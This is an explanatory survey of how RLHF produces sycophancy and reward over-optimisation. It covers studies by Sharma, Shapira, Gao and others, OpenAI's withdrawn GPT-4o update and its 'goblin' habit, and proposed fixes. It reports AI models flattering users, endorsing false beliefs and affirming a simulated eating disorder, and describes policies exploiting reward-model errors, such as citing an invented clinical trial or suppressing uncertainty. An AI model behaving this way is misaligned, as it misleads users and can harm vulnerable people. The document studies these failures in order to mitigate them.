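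P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if response A has more of the feature, −1 if response B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is a weight learned from the choices. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a score built from named features. It correctly predicted 71.3% of new choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response annotators chose, though not always the best. But no single feature changed a response's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and annotators also favoured truthful responses.

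Agreement is often the right response, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had an AI judge record both whether a user's claim was valid and how strongly each response supported it. When one response agreed with the user more than the other did, people chose it about 59% of the time in Anthropic's data and in Chatbot Arena, and about 52% of the time in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries.

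Some of this preference is harmless, because people also favor agreement when the user's claim is valid. The datasets differ most on mistaken claims about morality or relationships. For these claims, Chatbot Arena's voters chose the more agreeable response over the less agreeable one by a margin of 23.4 percentage points. The margin was 3.4 points in Anthropic's data, and people in Community Alignment chose the more agreeable response slightly less often than the less agreeable one. The preference for agreement therefore seems to depend on who judges the responses and what the project asks them to do.

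Sharma and colleagues also tested well-written sycophantic replies. They had a model write persuasive replies agreeing with each of 266 common misconceptions, using a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored these replies above a plain correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time.

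Annotators who couldn't look anything up also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging replies to someone else's mistaken belief, so this experiment measures how well falsehoods persuade people, not how much people enjoy being agreed with.

Optimizing against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But during reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to repeat mistakes and to tailor its feedback to the user's tastes. It was already somewhat sycophantic when reinforcement learning began.

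The reward model could have discouraged sycophancy more. Adding a request for truthful answers to the conversation it was scoring led it to select less sycophantic responses. In another test, a model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 replies to each of the hardest misconceptions. The Claude 2 reward model chose a sycophantic reply for about 75% of these misconceptions, while a perfect judge would have had to choose one for about 25%.

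### How a slight bias grows

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain mathematically how a slight preference for agreement can become a large change in behaviour. They consider prompts that reveal a false belief and divide the possible replies into those that agree with it and those that correct it.

Only comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one can show whether annotators favour agreement. For each of these pairs, let P be the share of annotators who choose the agreeing reply. The bias towards agreement is the average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over these pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the choices exactly, this average equals the mean reward score of the agreeing replies minus that of the correcting replies. For example, if 62% of annotators choose the agreeing reply in every pair, the bias is ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5.

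Agreeing replies can win most comparisons without having a positive average gap. Suppose they win 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing reply is plainly dangerous. They still win 54% of comparisons overall, but the average gap is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.6, or about −0.1, because the logarithm heavily weights the lopsided result.

Policy training then multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(r/β), following the formula for the best policy. If every agreeing reply scores 0.5 higher than every correcting one, the odds of agreement grow by a factor of exp(0.5/β):

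| Agreement with the false belief before training | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 52% | 64% | 83% |
| 10% | 15% | 23% | 45% |
| 1% | 2% | 3% | 7% |

In the first row, a policy trained with a weak KL penalty agrees with the false belief much more often than annotators chose the agreeing reply. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the penalty's weight, so in their paper a larger β means a weaker penalty.) Even a smaller bias can matter. If annotators chose the agreeing reply 56% of the time, the gap would be 0.24, and a model that started at 40% would agree 64% of the time at β = 0.25.

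When scores also vary within each group, the general result is:

change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z

Here A is 1 for an agreeing reply and 0 for a correcting one, and Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's replies. The covariance, also calculated over those replies, is positive if agreeing replies tend to get larger values of exp(r/β). Training increases sycophancy when the covariance is positive and reduces it when the covariance is negative.

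With only two groups of replies, the covariance is p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀), where p is the probability that the reference model agrees, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) for agreeing and correcting replies. For the model that starts at 40% agreement and trains at β = 1, the change is 0.4 × 0.6 × (1.65 − 1) / 1.26, or about 12 percentage points, where 1.26 is the average of exp(r/β) over all replies. For the model that starts at 1%, p(1 − p) is only about 0.01, so agreement increases very little. A model that almost always corrects the false belief about antibiotics is therefore fairly safe, but an unsure model can come to agree with it much more often.

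The difference in average score between agreeing and correcting replies reliably predicts whether training will increase agreement only when the KL penalty is strong. Suppose all correcting replies score 0, while nine in ten agreeing replies score −1 and the rest score 3. Agreeing replies average −0.6, which suggests that training will reduce agreement. If 40% of the model's replies agree before training, that share falls to 38% with a strong penalty (β = 4). With a weaker penalty (β = 1), it rises to 61%, because training favours the few agreeing replies that score 3. Best-of-n sampling with a large n can increase sycophancy in a similar way.

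Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the bias is strongest when annotators judge replies to their own prompts. If they are right, Anthropic's use of this format would make sycophancy worse.

### Testing the explanation and correcting the reward

The theory assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect training, so Shapira and colleagues checked its predictions with real reward models. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

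The researchers then applied best-of-n to new replies. A larger n made the chosen reply agree with the user more often on prompts where agreement had the higher average score, and less often on the others. A model trained with PPO also agreed more often than the version with supervised fine-tuning alone. These results support the link between reward scores and behaviour, but they don't show that annotators caused the gaps in the scores, because the researchers didn't measure the annotators' choices used to train those reward models.

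Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief:

λ = max(0, β log(m₁/m₀))

In the example where every agreeing reply scores 0.5 higher, λ is 0.5. Subtracting λ from the score of each agreeing reply removes the gap, so a model that agreed 40% of the time before training still does afterwards. The researchers proved that, of all models that agree no more often than the reference model, the corrected model is closest to the one ordinary training would produce. It therefore keeps as much as possible of what the model learned from other preferences.

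The penalty prevents sycophancy from increasing but doesn't remove what was already there. It also requires software that can recognise both a false belief and a reply that endorses it, even when either is only implied. If this software makes systematic mistakes, the policy may learn to exploit them. Shapira and colleagues derived this penalty but didn't train a model with it. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a simpler penalty on agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-n.

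### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report of someone who pretended to have an eating disorder, asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and received them.

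OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on a weighted mixture of rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings rather than preference comparisons. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

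User ratings can reverse which reply training favours even when they make up less than half of the total reward. Suppose the main reward is one point higher for a correcting reply than for an agreeing one, while the reward from user ratings is two points higher for the agreeing reply. If the ratings make up 10% of the total reward, the correcting reply leads by 0.9 − 0.2, or 0.7. If their share rises to 40%, the agreeing reply leads by 0.8 − 0.6, or 0.2.

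OpenAI's usual tests didn't detect the problem. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the update did well on automatic tests of mathematics, coding and chat. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

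The release began on Thursday, 24 April and finished the next day. On Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the later account, it also promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its measured results were good.

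This episode is good evidence that approval from users can hide sycophancy, since the users who tried the update liked it. It's weaker evidence that the ratings caused the problem, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish a test of the same update without the new reward.

### Sycophancy before preference training

Preference training can't be the only cause if models are already sycophantic when it begins. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 after each stage of training. These are small open models whose developers released intermediate versions. The researchers measured how often each version abandoned a correct answer under pressure, agreed with a user's opinion, or was too accommodating when giving personal advice. Averaging their results over the three models gives:

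| Behaviour | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agreeing with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Accommodating personal advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning had a much larger effect on personal advice. In the opinion test, the model chose between two options, so guessing could produce a score of 50%.

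Human preferences could still contribute to sycophancy despite these results. AI judges and fixed rules, rather than human annotators, produced most of the preference data for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Language models also wrote most of Tülu 3's demonstrations. If preference training had made those models sycophantic, supervised fine-tuning could have passed the sycophancy on to Tülu 3.

Studies also disagree partly because they measure different things. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured how much more probability a model gave its own answer than a user's suggested answer, and how much the suggestion reduced that gap. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the suggestion eliminates the gap. A trained model may therefore switch less often than its base model because it started with a larger gap, even if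 suggestions reduce both models' gaps equally.

Tests on 13 versions of open models showed two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. A claim about the answer, placed before the question, already influenced every base model, and a professor's claim had more influence than an unreliable person's. When the user objected to a model's answer without giving a reason or another answer, base models mostly kept their answers, but every version with further training was more likely than its base model to give in.

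Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, found more yielding before that stage. They examined 741 versions from 30 lines of open models, mostly using moral questions. They wrote each model's first answer themselves, then had the user disagree. Most lines of models abandoned these answers under pressure before fine-tuning began. Models may abandon an answer more readily if they would not have given it themselves, which could explain part of the difference from Yao and colleagues' results.

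Earlier training data also matters. OLMo 3 became more likely to yield to a stated opinion when its developers added examples of instructions and replies near the end of its training on text. Before then, a stated opinion raised the probability that the model would abandon its answer by 24 percentage points more than a neutral remark did. Within 2,000 training steps, that difference grew to 59 points. A modern base model may therefore have already learned some of an assistant's habits.

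Later training raised or lowered the average amount of yielding only modestly, but it largely determined which questions a model yielded on. For Tülu 3 8B, the version from just after preference training was a much better guide to the final model's weak points than another model trained from the same base, which was a poor guide. Testing a related model is therefore not a reliable substitute for testing the one users will get.

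### Preference data that looks neutral

Preference training can increase sycophancy even when the data contain no visible preference for agreement. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo-3-7B factual questions and then challenged its correct answers. The model changed to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after DPO.

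In about half of the DPO data, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model generally writes better answers, but it was also 22.5 times as likely to give in when challenged. Training on these pairs alone produced a model that gave in 35% of the time. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels reduced that rate to 0.6%.

The explanation follows from DPO's implied reward. If one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is:

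log(probability under the chosen model / probability under the rejected model)

Training rewards whatever the chosen model does more often than the rejected one, including habits that don't appear in the data. Giving in when a user corrects the model would earn a reward of roughly ln(22.5), or 3.1, although hardly any of the examples involve such a correction.

Blank and colleagues also checked whether the mechanism described by Shapira and colleagues could explain this result. An AI judge found agreement with the user in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time. The visible content of the data therefore discouraged agreement with false beliefs, so a general preference for agreement can't explain the increase. The two mechanisms can coexist, since one depends on what annotators prefer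 and the other on which models wrote the responses.

Removing suspicious examples didn't help, even when the researchers removed 60,000 of them using a method that had worked for another unwanted behaviour. Imitating only the chosen responses increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, so the contrast with the rejected responses mattered. Drawing responses from many models also produced less sycophancy than using one fixed pair of models. Blank and colleagues recommend choosing models that are about equally sycophantic to write the chosen and rejected responses. They tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and one kind of sycophancy.

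An AI judge's instructions can add another bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with rubrics that either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and social harmony. The model inappropriately agreed with users about three percentage points more often when the rubric emphasised these values. They chose these values because they were likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes increased sycophancy and sometimes reduced it.

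### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Current models still often give in to users during long conversations. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had an AI system play a user who sent five messages, responded to the model's replies and often pressed for a particular answer. An AI judge then checked whether the model changed its position without good reason, gave undeserved praise or recommended actions that the evidence didn't support. Among eight widely used models, the share of conversations with such a failure ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke sycophancy and favoured difficult ones, so these figures don't show how often such failures occur in ordinary conversations.

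Evidence from real conversations suggests that sycophancy varies by subject. In a passage Willison quoted in May 2026, Anthropic reports sycophantic behaviour in 38% of Claude's conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Both were exceptions among the kinds of personal guidance it studied. Models can also be sycophantic about factual subjects. BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) describes a study by UNESCO and University College London in which popular models quickly abandoned established climate science when users objected.

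Information about the user can also make a model more sycophantic without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. Earlier conversation that revealed someone's personality also raised it, even if that person wasn't the current user. Long analytical text unrelated to the user slightly reduced it, so length alone doesn't explain the effect.

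Telling a model to put accuracy first can greatly reduce sycophancy. In experiments by Pulipaka and colleagues, the instruction cut the failure rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from 27.4% to 3.1%. But it also made models colder and more likely to ignore what users had shared about their feelings. The researchers score warmth separately so that a model gets no credit for avoiding flattery by becoming dismissive. For the user with a cold, a good reply could acknowledge how miserable the cold feels and still say that antibiotics won't cure it.

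## What happens when the model exploits errors in the score?

Even if every annotator chose well, the reward model would still have to estimate scores for responses that nobody had compared. Some estimates will be too high and others too low. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, whether they score highly because they are good or because the reward model overrates them.

### Why selecting for the score selects for error

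Suppose a response's true quality is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the reward model's error is also equally likely to be 1 or −1, whatever the quality. The score is the sum of the two. The errors average zero over all responses, but a response scores 2 only if its quality and its error are both 1. The reward model therefore overrates every top-scoring response by 1, and a developer who keeps only those responses will overestimate their quality if they rely on the score.

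Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a more general formula. If quality and error are independent and both follow bell curves centred on zero, the average quality of responses with a given score is:

score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If quality and error have equal variance, responses that score 4 have an average quality of 2. If the variance of the error is a quarter of the variance of quality, the average is 3.2.

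Errors like these make training less effective but not harmful, because quality still rises with the score. Quality can fall if the reward model makes much larger mistakes on a few unusual responses. Suppose a model answers the question about antibiotics in three ways. A tenth of its replies are sound, with a quality and a score of 2. One in a thousand is a polished reply that cites an invented clinical trial. Its quality is −3, but the reward model gives it 5. The rest are vague, with a quality and a score of 0. Best-of-n then gives these averages:

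| n | Reward score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 32 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 256 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | −1.2 |

Increasing n mostly helps the reward model find a sound reply at first, but later mostly helps it find the one with the invented trial. This is over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while real quality falls.

Policy training has the same weakness. By the formula given earlier, the best policy would cite the invented trial 8% of the time at β = 1 and 78% of the time at β = 0.5. The KL penalty protects less well against the reply that cites this trial than against gibberish, because the reference model writes that reply once in a thousand attempts. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that the loss from training on a flawed reward instead of the true one can grow exponentially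 with the size of the errors and with 1/β.

### The curves Gao and colleagues measured

Measuring over-optimisation with people would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model instead, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. They scored 100,000 pairs of responses with it and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy against each of the trained reward models and tracked the policy's score from the gold model, which was not used in the optimisation.

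They measured the policy's distance from the reference model as d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, they used log n − (n − 1)/n, the upper limit on the divergence given earlier. These curves fitted the gold score R, with the starting policy's score set to zero:

- **Best-of-n:** R(d) = d(a − b × d)
- **Reinforcement learning:** R(d) = d(a − b × log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Roughly, a reflects how much the policy gains at first, and b how quickly the reward model's errors eat into the gain. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best-of-n curve is d(1 − 0.2d):

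| Distance d | Gold score | Plot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | █████████ |
| 1 | 0.80 | ████████████████ |
| 1.5 | 1.05 | █████████████████████ |
| 2 | 1.20 | ████████████████████████ |
| 2.5 | 1.25 | █████████████████████████ |
| 3 | 1.20 | ████████████████████████ |
| 3.5 | 1.05 | █████████████████████ |
| 4 | 0.80 | ████████████████ |
| 4.5 | 0.45 | █████████ |
| 5 | 0 | |

The gold score peaks at d = 2.5, where the slope 1 − 0.4d is zero, and falls back to its starting value at d = 5. By the divergence formula, best-of-n needs about 1,400 samples to reach the peak and would need about 200 billion to reach d = 5.

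The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and the curve then accurately predicted the gold score up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve is less reliable at very small distances, where its slope becomes infinite.

Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from the reference model than the other method did for the same improvement, so the same KL divergence can correspond to very different amounts of optimisation under the two methods. At equal reward scores, the methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

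Over-optimisation was less severe with larger reward models. For reinforcement learning, b shrank steadily as the reward model grew, while a hardly changed. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons didn't improve it.

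A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but both peaked at almost the same distance.

The gold judge is a reward model, so a policy that scores well with it might not produce responses people prefer. The experiment also leaves out annotators' mistakes.

### How far later work confirms the pattern

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reproduced this rise and fall with open models and a 7-billion-parameter gold judge in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. In some experiments, they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

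Methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO, follow a similar pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning curve to win rates judged by GPT-4. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in the square root of the divergence fit about as well as the curve. The evidence for a rise followed by a fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for any exact formula.

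In October 2026, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov reported a large fall in one policy's creative-writing rating in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Their gold judge had learned from Reddit votes on stories and agreed with 79% of votes it had not seen. Smaller judges learned from its choices and then supplied preferences for training policies. The policy trained with a judge that reasoned in words before choosing reached a gold rating of 803, on a scale like the one used for chess players, then fell to 501. By then, a policy trained with an untuned version of the same judge had a rating of 542.

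Better test accuracy didn't prevent this. At every size, judges that reasoned before answering matched the gold judge's choices between human-written stories more often than judges that answered directly. Yet training with the direct judges produced policies with higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning may not be the cause. A limited check with another AI judge was inconclusive.

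In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, M. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved that the greatest possible gain grows roughly as the square root of either log M or the allowed KL divergence, whichever is smaller. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, doubling the gain from a thousand comparisons would require a trillion.

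Their experiments used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold judge. The peaks fitted √log M closely, but plain log M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. They tested best-of-n and an idealised form of policy training, and left human preferences and actual policy training to later work.

There is less evidence from human comparisons. Coste and colleagues describe signs of over-optimisation in earlier RLHF projects, including OpenAI's work on summaries, as anecdotal. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) describes a partial test from Anthropic's 2022 project. Anthropic split its human comparisons in two and trained a reward model on each half, then used one to train the policy and the other to check it. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. This gap may understate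 the problem, because both reward models came from language models trained on the same text and could share mistakes.

### OpenAI's goblins

The simulations measure a general decline in quality, but a reward can also teach a single odd habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a case in ChatGPT. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often. It used these creatures in metaphors. OpenAI noticed the increase but did not consider it alarming.

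The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced much of it to an optional "Nerdy" personality. Users who chose it got a model instructed to be playful and enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so they averaged about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest.

The instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that contained neither word. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the outputs with the creature words. The percentage doesn't measure how much higher those scores were. OpenAI does not say whether the reward was trained on human comparisons, so we can't conclude from this case that annotators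 preferred those words.

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But as creature words became more common in Nerdy responses during training, their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without those instructions. The same parameters produce both kinds of response, so an update meant for one can change the other.

Supervised fine-tuning can then spread the habit. When developers use responses that mention goblins as demonstrations, a model trained to imitate them mentions goblins more readily. OpenAI found many responses that mentioned goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with overused mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were appropriate.

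The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. However, GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. The company added an instruction to Codex, its coding assistant, to suppress these mentions.

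The evidence for the reward's role is good, since the creature words were concentrated in the style the reward trained, and the reward gave them higher scores. The explanation of how the words spread is plausible but less certain, because OpenAI doesn't report comparing the model with one trained without the reward.

### Biases in current reward models

Mentions of goblins are easy to search for once someone notices them, but other biases only show up in controlled tests. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one that led RewardBench 2 at the time, and found several such biases.

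To test for length bias, researchers paired wrong answers to school mathematics problems with correct answers of about the same length, then had a model expand the correct answers to nearly three times as many words. The oldest reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one much more often when the correct answer was long. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove this bias, had the opposite fault and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

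All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it expressed doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. A policy trained on these scores could learn not to express its uncertainty. The order of the options in multiple-choice questions also affected the scores.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists other superficial features that can raise a score, including bold text and exclamation marks, as in "Sure!".

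Fein and colleagues propose a fix that doesn't require retraining. To correct the bias against uncertainty, they collect the reward model's hidden states for answers with and without an expression of doubt. They average each group, and the difference between the two averages gives a direction in the space of hidden states. They then remove the part of each new hidden state that lies along that direction before the reward head computes the score.

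Suppose a toy model's hidden state has two numbers, the first representing length and the second correctness. The reward head multiplies them by 0.5 and 1 and adds the results, so a response with the hidden state (3, 2) scores 3.5. Removing the length direction changes the hidden state to (0, 2) and the score to 2.

The repair reduced the biases involving length and uncertainty, and the effect of answer order in three of the five models. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1% after the repair for uncertainty and fell to 69.3% after the repairs for length and answer order. When the models picked among 64 answers to each mathematics problem, their average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8% after the repair.

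The method works less well when a bias overlaps with something useful. Removing the direction for agreement with the user also reduced agreement with users who were right. The reward models also scored text slightly higher or lower when it resembled the writing of particular language models, and this preference had no simple direction to remove. The researchers did not train policies with the repaired reward models, so it is unclear how much the repair would reduce over-optimisation.

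### Reading and editing what a model has inferred

The repair requires someone to suspect a bias first. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) try to make a preference model's inferences readable, so that people can correct mistakes they weren't looking for. For example, if someone picks a film for its director, the model might wrongly infer that they like its humour.

The method first prompts a language model for reasons why someone might choose each option. It condenses these reasons into 10 or 15 named qualities, such as "emotional depth", and finds a direction for each one in the numerical representation of the options. A preference model can then learn weights for these qualities instead of thousands of unnamed numbers. After a choice, the software can show the person what it has inferred, for example that they love emotional films, and let them change it.

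The researchers tested this on about 450 people choosing between responses to moral dilemmas and about 450 choosing films, with 20 choices each. On choices not used to train the model, predictions based on the named qualities were 8.1 percentage points more accurate for dilemmas and 6.8 points more accurate for films than predictions based on the same number of random directions. Random directions are a weak baseline, but the named qualities also predicted choices at least as well as the directions that captured the most variation among the options.

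Letting people correct the inferences usually raised accuracy further. For dilemmas, accuracy rose by 4.5 points when people could keep or delete each inference and by 2.3 points when they could change its strength. For films, changing the strength added 2.6 points, but keeping or deleting inferences had no clear benefit. People still preferred the summaries of their taste edited this way, so a person's approval of a summary doesn't prove that it predicts their choices better.

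Wojtowicz and colleagues also applied the method to chatbot responses and found qualities such as conciseness, clarity and emotional resonance. These qualities captured only about 6% of the variation between responses, compared with 15% for the dilemmas and films. The researchers did not test them with people. The method might help developers find a misplaced preference for goblins, but no one has yet used it to repair a reward model in RLHF.

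### Stopping early

A developer can avoid the downward part of the curve by stopping training near the peak. In Raychev and colleagues' experiment, this would have kept the policy at 803 instead of letting it fall to 501. It is hard to know when to stop because the score used in training keeps rising, so the developer needs another measure, such as regular human comparisons or a reward model with different weaknesses.

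The KL penalty can have much the same effect. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty made the gold score level off sooner but did not improve it at a given distance from the reference model. They warned that this might depend on their settings. Ackermann and colleagues got higher win rates with the penalty, which is compatible with this result because a policy that drifts less may avoid the decline.

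Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, forecast the early part of the curve before any optimisation. Several people rate each item in a small sample, and a formula uses their ratings and the reward scores to estimate the coefficients A and B in:

gain ≈ A × d + B × d²

When B is negative, this has the same shape as the best-of-n curve. The forecasts worked well on human ratings of summaries, translations and stories, but only up to d ≈ 0.3. A developer can use them to judge whether gentle optimisation is worthwhile, but not to locate the peak. A negative B also doesn't mean that quality will eventually collapse.

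### Collecting fresh comparisons

Stopping training early limits the damage from a reward model's errors. Training the reward model on comparisons of the current policy's responses can correct those errors, for instance if annotators reject replies that cite invented trials.

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to estimate the benefit. If k rounds of training each cover a distance of d/k, and a and b stay the same, the total gold score is:

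d(a − b × log d + b × log k)

With a = 1 and b = 0.2, one round covering a distance of 10 would gain 5.4, while four rounds of 2.5 would gain 8.2. This estimate assumes that distances from successive rounds add up. New comparisons also don't change a, so in this model they don't reduce the ordinary random errors that make every top score a little too high.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with small models and a simulated judge. Over-optimisation shrank as the reward models learned from newer responses, but most methods improved little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

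Keeping the comparisons from every round worked better than using only the latest ones. Restarting each round from the supervised model was also safest. When the researchers continued from the previous policy, a badly over-optimised policy often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. However, restarting wouldn't remove a habit that had already entered the demonstrations, as the goblin habit had at OpenAI.

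### Combining several reward models

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models. Suppose five models give a sound reply scores between 1.8 and 2.2, with an average of 2, and give a flawed reply scores of 9, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, with an average of 2.4. Averaging favours the flawed reply because one model scored it far too high. Using the lowest score favours the sound reply, at 1.8 against 0.5. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement between the models from the average has the same effect.

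This requires a common scale, since annotators' choices determine only the gaps between scores. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss that keeps the average of each pair's two scores near zero.

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random starting values. Both cautious ways of combining them eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-n, even with 12,500 samples and a quarter of the labels wrong. With PPO, the combined models also needed a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the final gold score.

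Those experiments used simulated labels. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons for two of their three tasks and reached a less hopeful conclusion. Their reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data but often gave their highest scores to different responses when scoring the same 16 new ones. Ensembles worked better than single reward models, especially when their members were built from language models trained separately on text, though this separate training makes the best ensembles expensive.

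An ensemble can't correct a mistake that all its members make. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging more reward models brings the policy's performance closer to that of a policy trained on the true reward if the models' errors cancel out, but not if the models share an error. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with ensembles still exploited such errors. Summaries became too short when rewarded for factual accuracy and too long when rewarded for general quality, and the chat assistant overused formulaic answers.
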